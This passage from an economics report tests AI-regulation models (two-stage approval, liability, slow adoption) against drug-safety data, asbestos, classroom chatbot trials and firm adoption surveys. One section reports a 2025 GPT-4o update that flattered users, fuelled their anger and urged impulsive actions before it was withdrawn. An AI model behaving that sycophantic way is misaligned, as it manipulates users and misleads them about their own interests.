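Guerreiro and colleagues also treat irreversible use too quickly. They give the second period no weight, so the regulator simply permits or forbids the technology and has no reason to run a test. But as in Gans's irreversible case, a test that locks in 1% of people can still protect the other 99%. Two-stage approval should therefore be useful here too, with a test size that accounts for the testers who are locked in.

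A more serious limit comes from an earlier version of the same work, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and revised in 2024. In that version, the developer also chooses how novel to make the algorithm, and more novel algorithms are more useful but less predictable. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome, because the developer may choose a level of novelty that isn't best for society, and a regulator who judges each product as it arrives has little influence over which products developers build. The stronger result in the 2026 version depends on dropping this choice and starting from a finished algorithm.

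### Whose beliefs count as correct

Two-stage approval achieves the outcome the regulator believes is best. Guerreiro and colleagues state that they measure welfare with the planner's beliefs, which the households in their model share. If the regulator has misjudged the risk, the policy produces exactly the outcome the regulator mistakenly thinks is best.

The next table gives the net value of each test in the example, as a percentage of the loss society would expect from exposing everybody in the first period. For simplicity, we assume the whole gap between the two ratios comes from a difference of belief.

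| | Regulator is right (ratio 0.1) | Developer is right (ratio 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 |
| Test on 1.25% of people | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| Test on 11% of people | −3.75 | 11.25 |

The small test is better than a ban whether the regulator or the developer is right about the risk, so they should be able to agree to prefer it to a ban even if they disagree about everything else. They will not agree on the large test, because it is best if the developer is right and harmful if the regulator is right, and the model gives no way to tell which of them is right.

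Mistaken caution leads to a small test, which has a 75% chance of giving no information. If it gives none, the regulator withdraws the algorithm for good. The withdrawal is permanent because there are only two periods. A regulator who could repeat the test would have a 68% chance of learning something by the fourth attempt, but that would mean four rounds of delay.

The results also have to persuade the person who reads them. Suppose a harmful algorithm passes the test one time in five and a safe one always passes. A regulator who starts with a 50% probability that the algorithm is harmful lowers it to 17% after a pass and approves, since the cutoff in the running example is one third. A regulator who starts at 90% lowers it to 64% after the same result and orders a withdrawal.

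Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval only in some cases. Liability after the fact works well when developers know much more than regulators, mostly agree with them, and can pay for the damage they cause. They see the American reliance on lawsuits and existing consumer law as suited to that situation, and the European bans and test programmes as suited to deep disagreement. Regulators also have more reason to act in advance when harm is hard to trace to a particular developer.

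### When the regulator is too afraid

Guerreiro and colleagues worry about developers who see too little danger. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider the error of overestimating danger, which they call hyperanxiety. They start from Acemoglu and Lensman's advice to adopt slowly if damages are large, and point out that somebody must first estimate the damages. Acemoglu and Lensman's model doesn't include learning about the size of damages. In it, years without a disaster lower the estimated chance of one but don't change its assumed severity.

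Waiting therefore never corrects an overestimate of severity. If the planner in the baseline wrongly puts a sector's damage at four times its output instead of twice, adoption there moves from year 29 to year 40. Starting from a µ of 40% instead of 20% causes about the same delay, moving adoption to year 41.

Carpenter and colleagues define a red line event as one whose expected loss would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI. They worry that a regulator could do so because of a single vivid scenario whose probability or loss is exaggerated. They propose that an agency write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate the probability and loss of each. The agency would then revise its overall estimate, publish it, and write another scenario.

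The precedent is American terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined attack, in one case a car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. That exercise mainly estimates what the attack would cost, but Carpenter and colleagues also want a probability, which is much harder to estimate for something that has never happened. Insurers may also be reluctant to take part. Guerreiro and colleagues note that major insurers have been trying to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies.

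In the model, a false alarm does the most damage early. Suppose the estimate is an average over rounds, the red line is at 50, and the average so far is 40. An exaggerated scenario with an expected loss of 100 raises the average to 60 if it is the third one considered, but only to 46 if it is the tenth. Averaging would dilute a true alarm in the same way, so this is a reason to consider many scenarios early, not to ignore later ones.

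Separating the writers from the underwriters helps if the underwriters stay calm. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters correct their frequency estimates more sharply for more exaggerated scenarios, and derive a condition under which this correction outweighs the effect of the alarming story. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, the procedure can be worse than having none, because an analyst who never heard the story would not have panicked.

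That analyst, though, would make the more common mistake of relying only on past events and missing harms that have not happened yet. If they would notice an imagined catastrophe one time in four, their estimate would leave out, on average, three quarters of its expected loss. Carpenter and colleagues wrote the paper mainly to correct that error, and they treat the section on anxiety as a first attempt.

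Their model leaves out the benefits of AI, so a red line marks a level of danger without accounting for what society gives up by stopping there. This omission matters a great deal when only use can reveal the harm. A regulator who stops at a false red line is in the pessimist's trap, and writing more scenarios may or may not help it escape, since scenarios produce opinions rather than observations.

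### How far people disagree

Real estimates differ enough to matter in these models. Among AI's pioneers, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the threat AI poses to humanity, while Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton have dismissed such fears as overblown. Guerreiro and colleagues cite all three as evidence for their assumption of lasting disagreement. They also cite the survey by Karger and colleagues, which found experts and the public far apart on AI's economic effects.

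Risk estimates vary with the wording of the question as well as between people. The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 5% with one wording and 10% with another, and in Acemoglu and Lensman's baseline those two priors put full adoption eight years apart.

Most surveys of public opinion on AI have asked about general attitudes to its risks and benefits, not about the choices regulators face. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 adults about those choices in December 2025, in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read a balanced account of benefits and risks, then chose between pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing and in war. A proposal that put safety ahead of innovation was 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen than one that put innovation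 first. That gap was about four times as large as the gap between public and private control or the gap between international and national rules.

The preference for safety appeared in every country, though in China it was too weak to be statistically significant. It was strongest among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally. It was weaker among respondents with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job. These are presumably the people most like those who write the rules, so the public and its regulators may hold different beliefs, and both may differ from the developers, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues treat "society's belief" as a single thing.

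Lundgren and Tallberg's results cannot supply a value for µ, because someone may favour safety for different reasons. They may think harm is likely, expect to bear more of it than others, or expect to gain little from the technology. In the models, these are disagreements about µ, damages and benefits respectively. A trial can settle a disagreement about µ, but a clean test result will not change the mind of a warehouse worker who expects to lose a job to a system that works as intended, because that worker does not dispute the developer's estimate of the risk.

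## How quickly harms come to light and how easily use is reversed

People who disagree about the risk of a new technology can still check how long the harms of earlier ones took to appear and how hard it was to stop using them. Acemoglu and Lensman had no such data when they set the arrival rate, λ, at 5% a year (an average wait of 20 years) and the chance of getting stuck, η, at one half. The histories of drugs, asbestos and classroom chatbots offer some evidence on whether these choices are reasonable.

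### Drugs after approval

Drug harms are the best recorded, because a regulator approves each drug on a known date and publishes the problems found later. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on an American label) and public safety notices. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of the drugs, or 32%, had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

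If these harms had surfaced at a constant rate, λ would be about 10% a year, twice Acemoglu and Lensman's rate. In their model, that would bring full adoption forward from year 43 to year 32. A constant rate fits only roughly, though. The middle half of first events would have fallen between about 2 and 7 years after approval, but they fell between 2.5 and 6. Because problems started later and were closer together than they would have been at a constant rate, two years without problems after a drug's approval are weaker evidence of safety than the formula for µ implies.

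Newer drugs seem to show their problems sooner, although the studies count different safety actions. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* (Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, based on indirect signs of benefit, between 2011 and 2020. The agency later took a safety action on 36 of them (69%), a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions added an ordinary warning to the label, a step Downing and colleagues did not count, and only two were withdrawals.

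Of the 13 drugs whose early FDA approval required a safety analysis, 12 had a later safety action, compared with 24 of the 39 drugs without that requirement. The agency may have asked for more analysis of drugs it already suspected of causing harm, but Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active monitoring may also find more harm. If so, a government can raise λ by paying for better monitoring, though the models in this report take λ as given.

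Having more users may speed up the discovery of harms less than learning by doing implies. Drugs for rare diseases have few patients, yet *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* reports an average of 4.0 years to the first serious safety event, close to the median in Downing and colleagues' wider group. The comparison is rough because the definitions differ and the follow-up was shorter.

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that, among withdrawn drugs launched after 1960, the first report of a harmful reaction came a median of 4 years after launch and the first withdrawal a median of 10 years after. Acemoglu and Lensman assume an average wait of 20 years at a constant rate, which corresponds to a median of 14 and is slow for a drug, but not wildly so. The true wait might even be longer than they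 assume, since a study of withdrawn drugs leaves out any whose harm nobody has noticed yet.

The gap between the first report and the first withdrawal had a median of 3 years. Most of the models leave out this delay and assume that the planner stops as soon as the harm shows. In Keller and Rady's simplest case, with a benefit of 1 and average damage of 3 a year, a planner who can stop at once should start at any µ up to 53% if a harmful technology takes 20 years on average to break down. A three-year delay lowers this cutoff to 50%. If the breakdown takes only one year on average, the same delay lowers the cutoff from 93% to 77%. The delay therefore reduces the gain from finding harm quickly by about a third, from 40 percentage points to 27.

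Drug records could also be used to set the prior, µ, but its value would depend on what counts as harm. Among Downing and colleagues' drugs, µ would be 32% if any safety event counted and 1.4% if only the three withdrawals did. In Canada, according to *How safe are new drugs?*, companies or regulators withdrew 22 of the 528 new drugs approved from 1990 to 2009, or 4.2%. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the planner gives up the technology after a disaster, so a disaster is closer to a withdrawal than to a warning. All these drugs had passed clinical trials before they went on sale, so µ should be higher for an untested technology.

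### Harms that take decades

Some harms cannot appear for many years, however many people look for them. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, traces the mineral's history from the opening of the Canadian mines in 1879. In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1930 two government inspectors published the first health study of asbestos workers, which covered 363 people. They found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more and in none of those who had worked with it for less than four.

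Neither of the pure kinds of learning fits this pattern. Time alone would not have produced the evidence, because somebody had to breathe the dust. Hiring more people would not have produced it sooner, because new workers looked healthy. A few hundred workers were enough to reveal the harm once they had been exposed for long enough. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for this case, in which a side effect becomes visible only after enough time has passed at a given scale. For harms of this kind, watching a small early group for a long time reveals as much as rapid expansion and exposes far fewer people.

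Years without a disaster are also weaker evidence of safety when harm takes time to appear. At Acemoglu and Lensman's arrival rate, 15 years without a disaster lower µ from 20% to 11%. If the harm cannot appear for 20 years, those 15 years provide no evidence about the risk, and µ should stay at 20%. With asbestos, lung cancer usually appeared 20 to 25 years after a worker's first exposure, and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, after about 40 years.

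Factories also kept reducing the dust. By the time doctors could measure the effects of one level of exposure, employers could reply that conditions had improved and that the new level was safe. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". The same problem could affect research on AI, since developers replace models much faster than factories replaced ventilation.

Historians disagree about when the evidence against asbestos became good enough to act on. Bartrip's *Too little, too late?* argues that there was no compelling medical evidence until the late 1920s, and that earlier references look like clear warnings only in hindsight. By his account the evidence took about 50 years to arrive, compared with 19 in Gee and Greenberg's. An estimate of λ from this case alone therefore varies by a factor of more than two, depending on which account is used.

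Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate, made for Greenpeace, that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims. By 1965, most experts already accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma.

The European Environment Agency's first *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) covers 14 hazards, including asbestos, radiation and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The agency chose cases in which action came late despite early warnings, so averaging them would not give a typical λ. They show how long the wait can be, but provide little evidence of how often it is that long.

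The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) contains a review of 88 cases in which critics said regulators had acted against a risk that was not real. Only four turned out to be false alarms: a feared swine flu epidemic in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The reviewers conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

That conclusion is too strong for a technology whose safety people can learn only by using it. The count of four is a minimum, because some of the 88 cases remain unresolved and a regulator who blocks a safe technology before anyone tries it usually leaves no evidence of the mistake.

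### Harms that only a comparison reveals

Acemoglu and Lensman use chatbots in secondary schools as their example of a technology that people may be unable to give up. This has since become one of the better-studied uses of AI. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran an experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. They randomly assigned about 50 mathematics classes to practise with textbooks alone, with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, or with a tutoring version that was given the teachers' solutions and told to offer hints instead of answers. All the pupils then sat an exam without any help.

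During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with textbooks, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the tutor group did about as well as the textbook group, but the ordinary chatbot group scored 17% lower. Although GPT-4 solved the practice problems correctly only about half the time, Bastani and colleagues conclude that its errors mattered less than pupils' habit of asking for the solution. Pupils would still be tempted to do this with a more accurate chatbot.

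The pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and the researchers found the harm only by comparing them with classes that had no chatbot. Gans, by contrast, assumes that harms are certain to be discovered once everyone uses the technology.

In the running example, with µ = 30% and use that can be stopped, Gans's planner adopts everywhere and gets 0.73. The result changes if detecting harm requires a comparison group. Let the chance of detection be 4x(1 − x), where x is the share of the economy using the technology, so that detection is certain when half the economy uses it and impossible when all of it does. Full use is then worth only 0.19, because any harm would go undetected, and the best start is 52% of the economy, worth 0.68. When harms can be detected only by comparison, there is therefore a reason to hold some people back even if adoption is reversible.

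Researchers can sometimes find a comparison after adoption has spread. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require the student to manipulate a graph on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT appeared, college students' time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. The relative fall was 31% for high school students, and there was no detectable change for ten-year-olds.

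In supervised tests, on questions that the platform assigned at random, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The estimate is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the same method showed an 85% rise in the odds. A college that looked only at unsupervised results would have concluded that its students were learning more.

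The evidence is mixed. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Those with AI scored higher on a test taken without help straight afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them. In the models a technology is either harmful or safe, so more evidence moves µ towards 0 or 1. In this experiment the effect depended on how students used AI, so a planner would do better to keep a separate µ for each kind of use.

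### A harm found in three days

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* counts four days from release to withdrawal.

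This was learning by doing. The firm's testing before release had not stopped the update, but public use exposed the problem almost at once. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn". The models support this view for harms that anyone can recognise in a single conversation and that one company can end by restoring the previous version.

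Fewer harms may be like that than the episode suggests. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback from users and promised to give more weight to their long-term satisfaction. But flattered users, like the pupils in Turkey, are poor judges of the harm.

The flattery took three days to discover, while the evidence from ALEKS came out three and a half years after ChatGPT's release. The second wait was more than 400 times as long, so a single λ for AI leaves out most of what a regulator would want to know.

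### What limited releases have taught

How well two-stage approval works depends on how much a small test reveals, and the Turkish trial gives a rough idea. The chatbot lowered exam scores by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.022. If that estimate were exactly right, a second trial of the same size would have a 69% chance of showing a statistically significant loss, and a trial a quarter of that size would have a 23% chance.

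Cutting the test to a quarter of its size therefore cuts the chance of learning to a third. In Guerreiro and colleagues' formula, where the chance of learning is (n/κ)^a, this corresponds to an a of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 in the earlier example. With κ still at 20% of the population, the regulator's best test would shrink from 1.25% of people to 0.2%, and the developer's would grow from 11% to 20%. This modest change in an unmeasured exponent widens the gap between their test sizes from ninefold to about a hundredfold.

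Small tests are likely to miss rare harms. If a technology seriously injures one user in 10,000, a test on 1,000 people has a 10% chance of including at least one case, rising to 26% with 3,000 people and 95% with 30,000. The testers would also have to recognise the technology as the cause. For small tests, the chance of including a case rises almost in proportion to the number of users, as Gans assumes, without the large gains from the very first testers that Guerreiro and colleagues assume.

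The closest real counterpart to Guerreiro and colleagues' two-stage policy is Project Glasswing, the restricted release of Claude Mythos. They describe its purpose as generating information about potential risks before wider deployment. They do not report who had access, what the testers found or whether the findings changed the later release, so we cannot estimate κ or a from the project. It would be useful to compare the problems found during the restricted release with those that surfaced only after a wider one.

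Financial regulators have much longer experience with sandboxes. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2015. Cornelli and colleagues (2024), whom Guerreiro and colleagues cite, mainly studied whether companies in the British sandbox found it easier to raise money. Easier fundraising matters to the companies and to competition, but it is not a measure of harm. To estimate how well a sandbox detects harm, a researcher would have to count the dangerous products it stopped and those that passed through and later hurt customers.

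### Stopping use and undoing harm

Some reversals were quick, some were slow, and some are still unfinished. The table lists the first credible warning, or the closest equivalent, beside the main response.

| Case | Warning | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | within days of release | withdrawal began 28 April 2025 | at most 3 days |
| Drugs launched after 1960 | first report of harm | first withdrawal | 3 years (median) |
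| Mercury poisoning, Minamata, Japan | 1956 | factory changed its process, 1968 | 12 years |
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1925 | phase-out from the 1970s | about 50 years |
| Asbestos, United Kingdom | 1898 | dust rules 1931, full ban 1999 | 33 and 101 years |

Reversal was fastest where one company controlled the product and could switch every user back. Drugs are also fairly easy to withdraw, and a withdrawal can be undone. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* records that the leukaemia drug ponatinib left the American market in 2013 because of dangerous blood clots and returned two months later, once the FDA judged that it was worth the risk for a narrower group of patients. But a withdrawal in one country does not apply in others. Onakpoya and colleagues studied 462 withdrawn drugs, of which only 43 were withdrawn worldwide and 179 in a single country. Some of those not withdrawn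 worldwide may never have been sold elsewhere.

Products built into lasting structures are much harder to remove. In the late 1960s and 1970s, water companies in New England laid more than 700 miles of pipe with a plastic lining that leached a toxic solvent. According to the European Environment Agency's 2013 report, the pipes still needed continuous attention decades after the leaching was discovered in 1976. Asbestos remains in buildings long after it was banned, and removing it safely costs billions.

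Harm can also continue after use stops. After the phase-out of leaded petrol, lead in children's blood fell quickly, in line with lead in the air, but the lead in soil remained. British deaths from mesothelioma were forecast to peak 50 to 60 years after asbestos imports did.

Acemoglu and Lensman combine these possibilities in η and assume that a stuck sector does growing damage forever. The cases suggest that people usually manage to stop using a harmful technology eventually, and how long that takes greatly affects when a sector should adopt. With η at one half, the baseline sector with average damage should adopt in year 35 if being stuck is permanent. If a stuck sector could return to the old technology after 35 years, the time from the acceptance of the mesothelioma evidence to the British ban, the baseline sector should adopt in year 24. If the return took three years, as with a typical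 drug, it should adopt in year 6. A regulator who could shorten the time to reversal would therefore gain nearly as much as one who could prevent people from getting stuck at all.

In schools, AI use is partly reversible. Rismanchian and colleagues found that the time students spent on word problems in supervised placement tests did not fall after ChatGPT's release, so colleges can keep chatbots out of an exam room. Outside exams, the gap in study time was still widening three years after the release. A national authority could probably restrict a particular model, as the American government did with two of Anthropic's in June 2026. Customers could use rival models in the meantime, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if a whole industry had to stop using AI.

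### The calibration beside actual adoption

American firms are adopting AI much sooner than the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, who waits 18 years in the baseline and finishes adopting after 40 to 60 years. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) used a language model to score the AI passages in large companies' annual filings. They found that the share of companies using AI in production or more deeply rose from 5% in 2022 to 21% in 2025. In the technology sector, the share was 62%.

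In the US Census Bureau's survey of firms of all sizes, 10% said in October 2025 that they used AI to produce goods or services. That share had risen 4 percentage points in a year, after rising 2.3 points the year before. The bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, and in late April 2026 the share was 19.8%.

Adoption has been speeding up so far, as it does on the planner's curve, but it is decades ahead of that curve. If year 0 is the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, the baseline planner would still have no sector using AI. In the version of the model that includes sectors with little potential for harm, the planner would have adopted AI in about 5% of sectors by year 3. If the odds of use keep growing as fast as they did in either set of figures, the share of firms using AI will reach 90% between 2032 and 2034, around year 10 of the model.

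That projection rests on a handful of observations, and the surveys count a firm that uses AI for one task the same as a firm that has rebuilt itself around AI. The share of firms using AI is therefore not the share of sectors that have switched to it. Even so, the gap is wide enough to cast doubt on the assumption that the new technology starts out no better than the old. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, even unregulated firms wait until year 18 to adopt because they would gain nothing by adopting earlier, whereas the firms in these surveys evidently expect to gain now.

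It is less clear that they are right. Yu and colleagues found that companies reported lower profit margins at lower levels of adoption and higher margins with deep adoption, but no difference in revenue per employee. These are associations, and more profitable companies may find it easier to invest.

Newer forecasts would change the calibration only modestly. Acemoglu and Lensman set their prior by doubling the medians from a 2022 survey of AI researchers. Doing the same with the 2023 survey gives a prior between 10% and 20%, which would put first use between year 12 and year 18. The median forecast for American economic growth in Karger and colleagues' 2026 survey is 2.5% a year, close to the calibration's lower growth rate for the new technology. The experts surveyed expect growth near the higher rate, 3.8%, only if AI outperforms people on most tasks by 2030.

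### Numbers that nobody has measured

The share of the damage that firms bear, γ/δ, is mostly guesswork. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate it with a square root, and asbestos suggests that the true share can be much smaller. In 1994 the manufacturer Turner Brothers arranged to pay up to £1 billion in claims. Gee and Greenberg put the expected European deaths at up to 400,000, which would amount to €400 billion at €1 million each. Turner Brothers was only one of many producers, so the ratio of these sums is not an estimate of γ/δ. Johns Manville, the world's largest producer, was still profitable when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 to deal with its claims. In the models, this kind of escape weakens liability.

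Nothing in these records supports using a range of one to five times output for damage in every sector, or assuming that damage grows as fast as the technology improves. Surveys can collect experts' opinions on both, but those opinions would be about events that have not happened.

The arrival rate for a large-scale AI disaster has the same problem. The drug figures describe harm to the people who take the drug, which doctors look for and report. Acemoglu and Lensman consider misuse that harms everybody, such as disinformation, which has no list of patients and often no unexposed group for comparison. An average wait of ten years might be a fair guess for a harm that shows up in exam results but far too short for one in the quality of elections.
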